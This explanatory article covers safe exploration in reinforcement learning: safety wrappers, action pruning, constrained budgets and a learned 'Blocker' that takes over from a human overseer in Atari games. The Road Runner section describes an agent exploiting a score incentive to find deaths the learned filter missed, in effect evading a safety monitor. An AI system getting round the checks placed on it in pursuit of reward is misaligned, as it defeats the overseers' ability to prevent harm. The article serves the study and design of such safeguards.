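# Safety wrappers for exploring reinforcement learning agents, and how agents learn to defeat learned action filters

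## What is safe exploration, and what does a safety wrapper do?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a reinforcement learning agent learn by trial and error without doing serious harm. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by acting and observing the results, rather than by copying correct answers. Some actions are too harmful to try even once, and an agent at the start of its training cannot tell which ones. A common approach is to leave the agent unchanged and put a second program, called a safety wrapper, between the agent and its environment. The wrapper checks each action before it takes effect and can block, replace or correct it.

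The problem is most pressing where a learning program controls something physical. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, give the examples of data-centre cooling, robots and self-driving cars, where temperatures, torques and distances must stay within limits from the first moment of operation. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends this requirement to language models that learn from people's preferences. Every policy that runs during training, not only the final one, must respect the harmlessness limits.

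### A robot near a drop

A wheeled robot might have to cross a loading dock of square tiles to reach a charging point, with a drop along one side of the dock. At each step the robot, or agent, is in some state, here the tile it stands on, and takes an action, here a move of one tile in any of four directions. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The reward might be −1 for an ordinary move, so that short routes score better, and −100 for going over the edge, which ends the attempt. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and is usually a neural network.

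The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The states, the actions, the probabilities of each next state, the rewards and γ together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of such a task. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. A model-free agent learns what to do directly from experience, without estimating the probabilities of each next state.

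Q-learning is the classic model-free method. It keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the agent adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the step size η sets how far the entry moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. Q-learning is called off-policy because the update does not depend on who chose the action or why, so it can also learn from old logs or from another controller's behaviour. For large problems, a neural network replaces the table.

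Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The simplest, REINFORCE, runs an episode and then shifts the policy's parameters in proportion to G ∇log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took and G is the return that followed. Actions that preceded a high return become more likely relative to those that preceded a low one. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, whose estimates of the return make the updates less noisy. In their basic form, these methods are on-policy, meaning they need fresh experience from the policy they are changing.

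### Why trial and error cannot be safe by itself

Suppose every entry in the robot's table starts at 0. On a tile beside the drop, the robot tries the three harmless moves. Each earns a reward of −1, which lowers its entry to −0.1 when η = 0.1. The entry for rolling over the edge is still 0, the highest of the four, so the robot chooses that move even without random exploration. The fall lowers that entry to −10, which is enough to keep the robot from repeating the move on that tile but doesn't change the entries for the next tile.

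A neural network generalises across similar states, so an agent that has fallen once may also avoid the neighbouring tiles, but it still has to fall first. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states that a model-free agent without prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. Similarly, the proof that tabular Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the fatal ones.

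The robot keeps falling even after it has learned where the edge is. The shortest route runs right beside the drop, and with ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, the robot has a 2.5% chance per step of rolling over the edge by accident, or about 22% per trip along ten such tiles. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that common exploration schemes make no attempt to avoid danger, and that more sophisticated ones could do more damage than random moves if they follow a bad plan consistently.

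A model-free agent in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe, while learning a car-racing task. Its training aimed for a high score rather than staying off the grass, so the figure describes ordinary reinforcement learning without a special deterrent. The competing methods had no unsafe steps, but only because they trained entirely inside a learned simulator. This approach requires a good simulator, and Saunders and colleagues doubt that one will exist for tasks that involve people, which are often the ones where safety matters most.

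### A negative reward after the harm, or a block before it

The robot already receives a reward of −100 for the drop, but this penalty comes only after it has fallen. Dalal and colleagues note that even a carefully shaped reward works only once the agent has broken the rule often enough for the bad result to spread back through its estimates.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, a setting similar to the loading dock. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava. Over five runs, the unprotected agent reached a reasonable average score but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Agents behind a shield, an action filter computed from a model of the grid, slipped in only a few times. The penalty was only as large as the reward, though, and a larger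 one might have deterred the unprotected agent better.

Saunders and colleagues tested a harsh penalty in the Atari game Pong, where they declared the bottom of the screen off limits. The penalty for going there was 46 points larger than the best return the agent could earn, so no score could make up for it. The agent still entered at a low rate that did not fall to zero. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old lessons as it learns new ones. An agent that has stopped visiting the forbidden zone no longer receives the penalties that taught it to stay away.

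To check, they took an agent that had mastered the game while a filter blocked its forbidden moves, and counted how often it still attempted them. It made 0.012 attempts per episode while it was still learning, 0.003 once they froze the network, and none once they also removed the randomness from its choices. When they removed the randomness but let it keep learning, it made 0.079. They tested only one game and one learning algorithm, but the results point clearly to continued learning as the cause of the attempts.

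A block prevents harm by stopping the forbidden action before it reaches the environment. The robot stays on the dock even if the agent forgets or explores at random. Safety then depends entirely on the filter recognising the action in time.

### A budget for harm, or none at all

Researchers also have to choose how much harm to tolerate, and they formalize this choice in several ways. The most popular is the constrained MDP, which assigns a cost to each step, such as 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return whose expected total cost is at most a budget d. Without discounting, d = 0.05 allows an average of one fall every twenty trips.

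*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven such formulations. A stricter one requires every episode, not just the average, to stay within the budget with probability 1. Another is stricter in a different way, requiring the cost of the current state and action to stay below a threshold at every step, again with probability 1. If the threshold is zero, the robot may not fall even once. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates this step-by-step rule with planetary exploration and healthcare, and with work that tries to satisfy it during training as well.

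In work on constrained MDPs, the violation in an episode is the expected cost minus the budget, so "zero violation" can still allow falls. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes how, under the loosest accounting, safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. With a budget of 0.05, for example, an episode with expected cost 0.10 followed by one with expected cost 0 gives a total violation of zero. A stricter standard requires every episode to stay within the budget, but a budget of 0.05 still lets the robot fall one time in twenty.

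Most of the wrappers discussed below aim for something closer to the step-by-step rule. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances, including at the start of training. Hitting a pedestrian would be catastrophic in this sense, while driving slowly during training would be tolerable. When outcomes are partly random, as when a robot crosses slippery tiles, it may be impossible to rule out harm unless the robot avoids those tiles entirely. Pranger and Könighofer's shields therefore capped the probability of eventual harm, at 0.01 in one version and 0.001 in the other.

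### The wrapper loop

With a wrapper in place, one step of learning runs as follows.

1. The wrapper receives the current state from the environment and passes it to the inner agent, the learning agent inside the wrapper.
2. The inner agent's policy picks an action, the proposed action.
3. The action filter, the part of the wrapper that decides, checks that action in that state.
4. If the action passes, the wrapper sends it on. If it fails, the wrapper sends a safe substitute or makes the agent choose again. Whatever reaches the environment is the executed action.
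5. The environment returns the next state and a reward.
6. The wrapper hands both to the inner agent. It may first swap the reward for a penalty, a negative reward for having proposed the blocked action.

Saunders and colleagues used this loop, building on a more general wrapper by David Abel and colleagues. The loop works without any knowledge of how the inner agent learns. Some designs instead give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, so they need a learning algorithm that can accept such a list.

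The last step involves an easily overlooked choice about what to record. Suppose the robot proposes to roll over the edge and the wrapper makes it stand still. If the agent's record pairs the proposed action with the observed result, rolling over the edge appears to leave the robot safely on its tile at a cost of 1. Adding a penalty to that record marks the proposal as bad. If the record contains the executed action instead, the agent learns about standing still but nothing about the edge.

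### Where a filter gets its knowledge

A filter needs knowledge that the agent lacks, and this knowledge can come from three sources. One is a rule written by a programmer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot helicopter with a program that overrides the learned policy and makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This approach works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. An agent that runs a power grid could fail in too many ways for designers to list.

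A model of the dynamics, which predicts what an action will lead to, applies to more situations. Pranger and Könighofer compute the risk of every action in every state from a formal model of the environment, which someone has to build. Their current tool handles only small state spaces. Dalal and colleagues instead learn a simple model from logged data. It predicts only how safety-relevant quantities, such as the distance to a wall, will change over a single step.

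The remaining source is labelled examples. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch the agent and block catastrophic actions, then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. Nobody has to write down what a catastrophe is, which helps when people can recognise danger more easily than they can define it. The weakness of a learned filter is that its examples provide evidence only about similar situations.

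### Harms at the last moment and harms far ahead

The filter's task also depends on how late a harm can still be prevented. In Pong, the paddle can turn back just before it enters the forbidden zone. Saunders and colleagues call such harms locally avoidable. Their experiments included only harms of this kind, so their overseer needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong, by contrast, may result from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the ball passes the paddle, no action can prevent the loss.

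The same robot can face either kind. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop. On a wet floor that cuts the braking to a quarter, it needs 8 metres. A filter that looks one tile ahead is enough for a slow robot on a dry floor but not for a fast one on a wet floor. Dalal and colleagues rely on the easier case, arguing that in many physical systems a correction over one or a few steps is enough if the limits leave some slack for inertia. They concede that the goal may be intractable in general.

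Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) show one way to look further ahead in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm starts with a backup policy that is safe but performs poorly. Before each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come, assuming the backup takes over right after the proposed action. If the total reaches the budget, the backup acts instead. They prove that every training episode then respects the budget with high probability, as long as the backup is safe and the model's margins of error hold. They also report that methods with guarantees often struggle to scale to complex tasks, while methods that scale typically fail to keep the agent safe as it learns.

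An engineer who puts a filter in front of a fixed controller can count the catastrophic actions the filter misses and expect a similar rate tomorrow if conditions stay the same. With a learning agent, that rate can change because the agent's proposals change with its rewards, which depend partly on the filter's decisions. If a missed action earns high reward, the agent will learn to repeat it. In the Atari game Road Runner, for example, an agent found a high-reward way to die that an early version of the Blocker let through. The filter's successes also affect learning, because a robot that the wrapper always stops at the edge learns from experience in which the edge never does harm.

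## How can a wrapper guide an agent it knows nothing about?

A wrapper can guide an agent it knows nothing about by controlling what passes between the agent and its environment. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes wrappers of this kind, called protocol programs, which carry a person's guidance to the agent. A protocol program needs no access to the agent's code and doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so engineers can switch to another learning algorithm without changing the wrapper.

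### Agent, human and program as functions

In this framework, the agent is a function L that takes a state and a reward and returns an action. L may have memory and may be random, so the definition covers Q-learning, policy-gradient methods and most other learners. The human is a function H, whose inputs and outputs can be of any type. For example, H might take the history so far and a proposed action, and return that action or a different one. The environment is an MDP, and the agent observes its full state.

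Like the agent, the protocol program P receives a state and a reward and returns an action. It can therefore take the agent's place, calling L and H internally. This also makes a wrapped agent a valid agent, which an engineer could put inside a second wrapper.

P controls the states and rewards that go to the agent and the actions that come back. Altering one, two or all three of these channels gives seven families of protocol. The simplest programs either alter nothing and return L(s, r), or bypass the agent and return H(s, r), which puts the person in full control. The framework excludes any method that relies on knowing the agent's algorithm, settings or prior knowledge.

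### Shaped rewards and simulators

This scheme covers several older ways of helping a learner. In reward shaping, the person adds a term to the environment's reward to steer learning. The program computes the new reward and passes it to L in place of the old one, so it can deliver any shaped reward a designer can specify.

Andrew Ng and colleagues devised a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state a potential φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns an extra γφ(s′) − φ(s). On the loading dock, φ could be minus the number of tiles between the robot and the charging point. With γ = 0.9, a move from five tiles away to four earns an extra 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4, and a move from five to six earns −0.4. Over an endless discounted path, the γφ(s′) from each step cancels the −φ(s) from the next, so only −φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's return from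 that state shifts by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues note in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) that practitioners rarely use this form. Most design rewards by hand, and those rewards may change which policy is best. A protocol program can deliver such rewards too, so the framework's generality doesn't ensure that the guidance is good.

Training in simulation is another special case. The program connects the agent to a simulator while the person watches the record of states, rewards and actions. Once the person judges the agent ready, the program connects it to the real environment. A program can also alter the states, such as by hiding confusing features early in training.

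### Removing actions in a grid with lava

The most important protocol for safety is action pruning, which removes chosen actions in chosen states. The person supplies a function Δ(s, a) that equals 1 if action a should not happen in state s and 0 otherwise. If the value for a proposed action is 0, the program passes the action to the environment. If it is 1, the program withholds the action and gives the agent the same state again with a penalty, repeating this until the agent proposes an allowed action.

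Abel and colleagues illustrate this on a grid where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −200 for falling into lava and 0 for everything else. An agent on square 34 moves down to square 33, and the program allows it. The agent then tries to move right, into the lava on square 43. The program blocks the move and returns square 33 as the agent's current position, with a reward of −200 or lower.

If a Q-learner's entries all start at 0 and its step size is 0.1, that report lowers its entry for moving right on square 33 to −20. The agent now prefers the other moves there, as it would if it had actually fallen into the lava once.

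The agent can't tell that it was blocked, because it sees only a large negative reward and an unchanged state, as it would after hitting a wall that carried a penalty. It is in effect learning in a different MDP, with such walls around the lava, and any algorithm that can learn an MDP can learn this one. This argument requires Δ to stay fixed, because if the person blocks a move one day and allows it the next, the agent's apparent environment changes during training.

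The program prevents every listed action from executing in its listed state, whatever the agent does, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent makes progress. A deterministic policy that ignored the penalty would propose the same blocked move forever, so progress depends on the agent either learning from penalties or choosing partly at random.

### Pruning with imperfect knowledge

Someone still has to decide which actions to prune. Abel and colleagues consider a person who knows roughly how good each action is. Let Q\*(s, a) be the true return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let Q_H(s, a) be the person's estimate. Suppose every estimate is within β of the truth. The rule is to keep an action if its estimate is within 2β of the best estimate in that state:

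Q_H(s, a) ≥ max Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

The margin is 2β because two estimates can each be off by up to β in opposite directions. With β = 1 and estimates of 10, 8.5 and 7 for three moves, the rule keeps the first two. The move estimated at 8.5 could be worth 9.5 and the one estimated at 10 only 9, so either might be the best. The move estimated at 7 is worth at most 8, so it cannot be the best.

The rule never removes an optimal action a\*. The estimate for a\* is at least Q\*(s, a\*) − β. Since a\* is optimal, this is at least Q\*(s, a′) − β for any other action a′, which is at least Q_H(s, a′) − 2β. The estimate for a\* is therefore at most 2β below the estimate for any other action, so the rule keeps it.

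The same steps limit how bad a kept action can be. Its true value is at least its estimate minus β, and its estimate is at least the best estimate minus 2β. The best estimate is at least the estimate for a\*, which is at least Q\*(s, a\*) − β. Adding up the errors gives

Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a\*) − 4β

The rule also leaves at least one allowed action in every state, since the action with the best estimate always passes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) shows why this matters. Its wrapper also works with off-the-shelf learning algorithms, but after a block the agent sees the episode end with a reward of −1, while a backup policy takes over in the real environment. The paper proves that the best policy in this altered environment never proposes a blocked action, provided every state has an allowed one. Otherwise, the best policy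 may still propose a blocked action, because rewards earned earlier can outweigh the penalty.

A simulator is one possible source of the bound β. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (Feng, Yin and Yang, 2019) analyses a simulator whose rewards and transition probabilities differ from reality by at most d. It proves that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal action values in the simulator differ from the real ones by at most d/(1−γ)². For d = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, action values range from 0 to 10 and the error is at most 1. For the same d and γ = 0.99, they range from 0 to 100 and the bound is also 100, so it rules out no possible error.

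Human judgement is the other obvious source. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and took over when they saw fit. Their corrections were worse than both a separately trained reference policy's own actions and human demonstrations, as judged by that policy's action values. The experiment did not measure β, and someone who steers a gripper poorly may still recognise a disaster, but the result makes it hard to assume that β is small on tasks like these.

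### Small losses that add up

Abel and colleagues state a stronger result than they prove. In their formula, the value of the agent's whole policy is never more than 4β below the best possible at any time during training. Their proof only compares taking a kept action once, and acting optimally afterwards, with acting optimally throughout, but an agent that is still learning may make another poor choice at the next step.

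The following check is not in their paper. Let D be the largest amount by which the policy's value falls short of the optimum in any state. A kept action costs at most 4β immediately, and from the next state the shortfall is at most D, discounted by γ. Therefore D ≤ 4β + γD, which gives

D ≤ 4β/(1−γ)

An example with a single state reaches this limit. One action earns 1 per step and the other 0.8, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.05. Always taking the better action is worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10. Taking the worse action once and the better one from then on is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, a loss of 0.2, or exactly 4β. If the person's estimates are 9.95 for the better action and 9.85 for the worse, both estimates are within β of the true values, and the rule keeps both actions. An agent that always takes the worse action then earns 0.8/(1−0.9) = 8, a loss of 2, compared with 0.2 for taking it once.

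A lemma by Feng and colleagues gives the same bound. If every action a policy chooses is within ε(1−γ) of the best action in that state, the policy is within ε of optimal. Setting ε(1−γ) = 4β gives ε = 4β/(1−γ).

The person could also skip the learner and always take the action with the best estimate. A 1994 result by Singh and Yee limits that policy's loss to 2β/(1−γ), half the limit for the pruned agent (restated in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, 2019). But the policy can never improve on the person's estimates. The pruned agent has a weaker guarantee while it learns, but the optimal actions remain available, so it may eventually reach the full value of 10.

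### Two experiments with perfect filters

Abel and colleagues tested pruning in two small domains. In both, a program written in advance blocked actions, because having a person watch every step would have been slow and laborious.

Their safety test used Catcher, a simplified version of Pong in which the agent receives a description of the game state instead of images. The game has no catastrophes, so they added a speed limit for the paddle and a large negative reward for exceeding the limit. The agent learned with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that restricts how far the policy can change in one update. They used an existing implementation and ran 16 trials, comparing an agent with a speed check to one without.

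The protected agent scored far better early on. After 400,000 actions, the unprotected agent had learned to avoid high speeds and its average score was close to the protected agent's, but its total return over the whole run was about five times worse. That gap depends heavily on the size of the penalty the experimenters chose for speeding. A more informative result is that the protected agent seemed to learn normally, even though blocks sometimes left its state unchanged for no visible reason. The filter could read the paddle's speed directly, so the test gives no evidence about filters that make mistakes.

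The second test used pruning to speed up learning. In Taxi, a standard test problem, the agent drives to a passenger, picks them up and drops them off at a destination. The program blocked every attempt to drop the passenger anywhere else, with a penalty of only 0.01. If the passenger can be left on any square of the 10 × 10 grid, there are 100 × 101 = 10,100 combinations of taxi and passenger positions. With the rule in place, the passenger can only be at the starting square, in the taxi or at the destination, which leaves at most 300 combinations.

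Pruning helped Q-learning, and it helped R-MAX much more, letting it solve the task after a few episodes. R-MAX builds a model of the environment and assumes that actions it hasn't tried enough give the maximum reward. It therefore tends to explore everything it can reach, which is probably why it benefited more from a smaller space. The same wrapper helped two very different learners without any change to their code, which supports the claim that the wrapper is modular, though only on one toy problem.

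### The price of not knowing the agent

Abel and colleagues argue that guidance designed for one algorithm may work badly with another, and that adapting it takes substantial effort each time. They also acknowledge that, with a general wrapper, the agent cannot ask the person useful questions and has no model of how the person produces advice. The person doesn't know what the agent has learned or how it explores, and so cannot pick the most informative advice.

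*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) suggests that not knowing how a learner works matters less when the teacher can watch it respond. The paper studies a simpler setting, in which a teacher chooses labelled examples for a learner of unknown design. The teacher can efficiently find a good set of examples by interacting with the learner, but without interaction can do no better than choose at random. A protocol program resembles the interactive teacher because it receives every proposal the agent makes, although the theorem is about labelled examples and not about rewards.

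Methods that change the learner can make better use of the same advice. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) presents a Q-learning algorithm that receives predictions of the optimal action values. If the predicted value of the best action is never too low, the bound on the learner's total loss depends on the number of state-action pairs whose predicted values are much too high, instead of on the number of all pairs. The algorithm can also limit its losses when the predictions are arbitrarily wrong, because it first explores enough to discover that the best action is better than predicted.

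Gupta and colleagues likewise show that good shaping can let a learner avoid exploring half of a maze, but their algorithm uses the shaping to scale its exploration bonuses and cap its value estimates. A wrapper that can only alter rewards has no access to either. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, derive optimal ways to teach through rewards, again for one family of learners.

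A pruning wrapper has no comparable way to recover from bad advice. If the person's estimates are less accurate than β implies, the filter may remove the best action, and the agent can never find out because that action never executes. For their own wrapper, Wagener and colleagues show that the resulting loss, apart from any due to imperfect learning, is at most 2/(1−γ) times the discounted probability that the best policy would have an action blocked. With γ = 0.9 and a probability of 1%, the bound is 0.2 out of a maximum return of 10.

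### From a table to a classifier

In a small world such as the lava grid, the program can store each blocked state-action pair in a table. The person can "retire", as Abel and colleagues put it, once the table contains every catastrophic pair, which may not happen until the agent has attempted each one.

A world with continuous states has infinitely many such pairs, so Abel and colleagues propose in an appendix to replace the table with a classifier. The person watches and blocks as before, while the program stores every visited state and action with the label "catastrophic" or "not catastrophic". The person then trains a classifier on these examples and tests it on held-out ones. If it passes, it takes over the blocking; otherwise, the person collects more data. Abel and colleagues did not try this with a person in the loop, but Saunders and colleagues later did.

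One of the three difficulties they foresaw is that a person may have to watch for a very long time to collect enough examples. They suggest enlarging the dataset by adding noise to real states without changing the labels, or by sampling extra states from an accurate model.

Training robots can still take a lot of human effort. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five real tasks with HIL-SERL, a method in which an operator corrects the robot as it learns, and the human intervention rate averaged 54%. Their own method, which hands most corrections to automated controllers, reduced this to 0.77% and raised the average success rate from 84% to 90%. The operator still had to be available as a safety override. The method is also not agent-agnostic, because the learner stores the corrections in its own memory. A safety overseer who blocks only catastrophes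 would intervene much less often than an operator helping a robot to succeed.

The labels may be less consistent than the plan assumes. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people stepped in after the robot's progress had stalled for a while, and that the value of its latest action hardly predicted when they intervened. A classifier that receives only the current state and action cannot reproduce a decision based on earlier steps. Clear instructions to block only catastrophes might reduce this problem.

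Abel and colleagues also foresaw that momentum would be a problem. With a fast car, as with the fast robot on a wet floor, someone needs to recognise the danger well in advance.

The classifier must still catch every catastrophic action, including kinds that its training examples do not cover. A held-out test gives limited assurance of this. Even a classifier that catches all 300 catastrophic examples in a random test sample could still miss about 1% of such cases, at the 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes that future cases resemble the test sample, but a learning agent keeps changing which states it visits and which actions it proposes.

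## What happened when a learned filter took over from a human overseer?

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested a learned filter that took over from a person in three Atari games. It blocked every catastrophe in two of them, but in the third the agent found a way to die that the filter did not block. The tests used a classifier scheme proposed by Abel and colleagues, who had argued that it would prevent all catastrophes if a classifier could learn to recognise them.

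### Training the Blocker

In the first phase of each run, a new agent played a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours while a researcher watched every frame and blocked catastrophic actions. A program recorded each state, the proposed action, and whether the researcher blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and trained the Blocker on these records. Finally, the Blocker replaced the human overseer, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stayed on permanently because the agent might still explore at random or forget what it had learned.

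The Blocker was a convolutional network, a kind of neural network suited to images. It took the game screen and the proposed action as input, and returned a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the action was to be catastrophic. In Pong and Road Runner, its input images were more detailed than the agent's, at 105 × 80 pixels in colour rather than 42 × 42 in grey.

The wrapper blocked any action whose predicted risk exceeded a threshold. Because missing a catastrophe is far worse than blocking a safe action, the researchers wanted a low threshold. At 0.05, for example, the wrapper would block an action that the network rated 94% likely to be safe. They suggest starting with a threshold so low that the Blocker stops many harmless actions, then raising it until the agent can learn the game. This finds roughly the strictest setting that still allows learning, which may not be strict enough to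 stop every catastrophe.

Atari games cause no real harm, so the researchers declared one outcome in each game catastrophic. Two of the agents learned with A3C, an actor-critic method, and one with Double DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

| Game | Catastrophe | What happened after a block | Learner | Catastrophes under the final Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up | A3C | None |
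| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent made the same move without firing | Double DQN | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent received a penalty and chose again | A3C | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, the unprotected agent died 5,000 times per million frames. The Blocker reduced this to 100 per million, a large improvement but still far from the goal of zero catastrophes.

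Blocking didn't seem to make the games harder to learn, even though it complicated them by sometimes moving the paddle up when the agent chose down. The protected agents improved faster and scored much better than agents that received penalties without blocks. Part of that gap may be because the penalties harmed learning, since in Road Runner the penalised agent sometimes got stuck with a policy that killed it quickly.

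The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had never overseen. The researchers used it to filter the actions of A3C agents with other network designs and settings, and of a Double DQN agent. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all of these agents still mastered the game.

### Why penalties alone didn't work

The agents that received only penalties started out under a human overseer who blocked their catastrophic actions. After that, nothing blocked those actions, but each catastrophe brought a large negative reward. In all three games, the catastrophe rate fell to a low level and seemed to stay there.

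In Road Runner, the penalty was 15,000 points larger than the best return the agent could earn. The penalty in Pong also exceeded the best possible return. Space Invaders was a weaker test because the Double DQN agent's training clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could be no larger than the reward for one successful shot. An agent might accept that penalty without having forgotten anything.

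In Pong, forgetting is the more likely cause, since the agent attempted catastrophic actions less often only when the researchers froze its network. They also tracked the probability that the learning agent's policy assigned to a catastrophic action. Even after the agent had mastered the game, this probability drifted between one in a billion and 0.3, and at the upper end of that range the agent would soon try the action again.

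*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains why agents can repeat catastrophes they had learned to avoid. An entry in a Q-learning table doesn't change until the agent revisits that state, but every update to a neural network can shift its estimates for other states. Many agents learn from a buffer of recent experience, and once the old catastrophes drop out of the buffer, the training data contains no evidence against repeating them. Keeping all past experience only slows the problem. If 100 of 10 million stored steps are catastrophes and each update samples 32 steps, only about one update in 3,000 includes a catastrophe.

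Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, even as dangerous ones become rare, so it can still recognize them. The method then subtracts λF(s′) from the agent's learning target, where F(s′) is the predicted probability of catastrophe from the next state and λ sets the strength of the fear. They prove that, with an accurate fear model and rewards between 0 and 1, this lowers average reward per step by at most λε if the best policy is in dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. But the fear model learns only from catastrophes that have already happened, so it can reduce repeats but cannot prevent the first one.

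Forgetting remains a problem in current methods. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots under safety limits while conditions changed. In one task, a running robot with a speed limit lost a leg or got it back every million steps. Existing methods generally could not respect the limits while retaining old skills. This is a harder problem than Pong, where the agent forgot even though the game never changed.

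### How the agent got past the Blocker in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. The bird can easily stay alive on Level 1 by running away. But if it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where an agent can earn more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Deep reinforcement learning agents were already known to use this trick. Each of these deaths counted as a catastrophe, so the Blocker was supposed to stop them.

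An early version of the Blocker took over from the human overseer, and at first the death rate was very low. It rose briefly a few times, but the agent's score fell during these spikes, so the agent wouldn't learn to repeat those deaths. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way of dying that raised its score. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker still stopped the usual version of this trick, but the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

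The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. Average deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. An even earlier version of the Blocker had also failed, letting through other fatal actions that the agent found.

Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as searching at random for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The agent doesn't need to know anything about the Blocker. If it happens to die in a way the Blocker misses, the extra points make it more likely to die that way again.

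### Wrong labels, or a search for weak spots?

The researchers worked out what had gone wrong by watching videos. They noticed that the top of the screen looks different from the rest, and concluded that this had presumably caused the network's mistakes. They don't report the Blocker's scores for those frames, or whether the labels they corrected came from that part of the screen.

The remedy depends on why the Blocker missed these deaths. If the overseer had marked similar deaths as safe, the Blocker was copying a human mistake, and more careful labelling would help. If the training data contained no such deaths, the network had failed to generalise, and correcting existing labels wouldn't obviously fix that. The twentyfold improvement after 20 minutes of corrections suggests that bad labels caused many of the deaths. But the labels were just as wrong during the first 16 million frames,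 when deaths were rare, so the later surge must have come from a change in the agent's behaviour.

Another possible cause, which the researchers don't discuss, is the wrapper's own rule for blocking actions. In Road Runner, the wrapper never blocked the action with the lowest score, so the agent always had at least one move available. If the coyote had trapped the bird in the corner and every move was fatal, the wrapper would still have let one through, even if the Blocker had recognised them all as catastrophic. Logging the scores would show whether this happened. It would also help to retrain the Blocker on the uncorrected labels from a new random start and see whether the same weakness came back.

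The researchers also tested a hostile agent in Pong, which they had trained in a modified game that gave points for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped its every attempt. But this agent had learned to enter the zone with no Blocker present, so its training had never favoured entries that a Blocker would miss. The Road Runner agent, by contrast, trained for millions of frames with its Blocker active and gained extra points from any suitable death that the Blocker failed to stop.

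Pong's catastrophe is also much simpler because it depends only on the paddle's height, and the ordinary game gives no points for entering the zone. The Pong Blocker's perfect record could be due to the simple rule, the lack of a reward for breaking it, or both. A fairer comparison would reward a Pong agent for entering the zone while the Blocker was on and let it train for tens of millions of frames.

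### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

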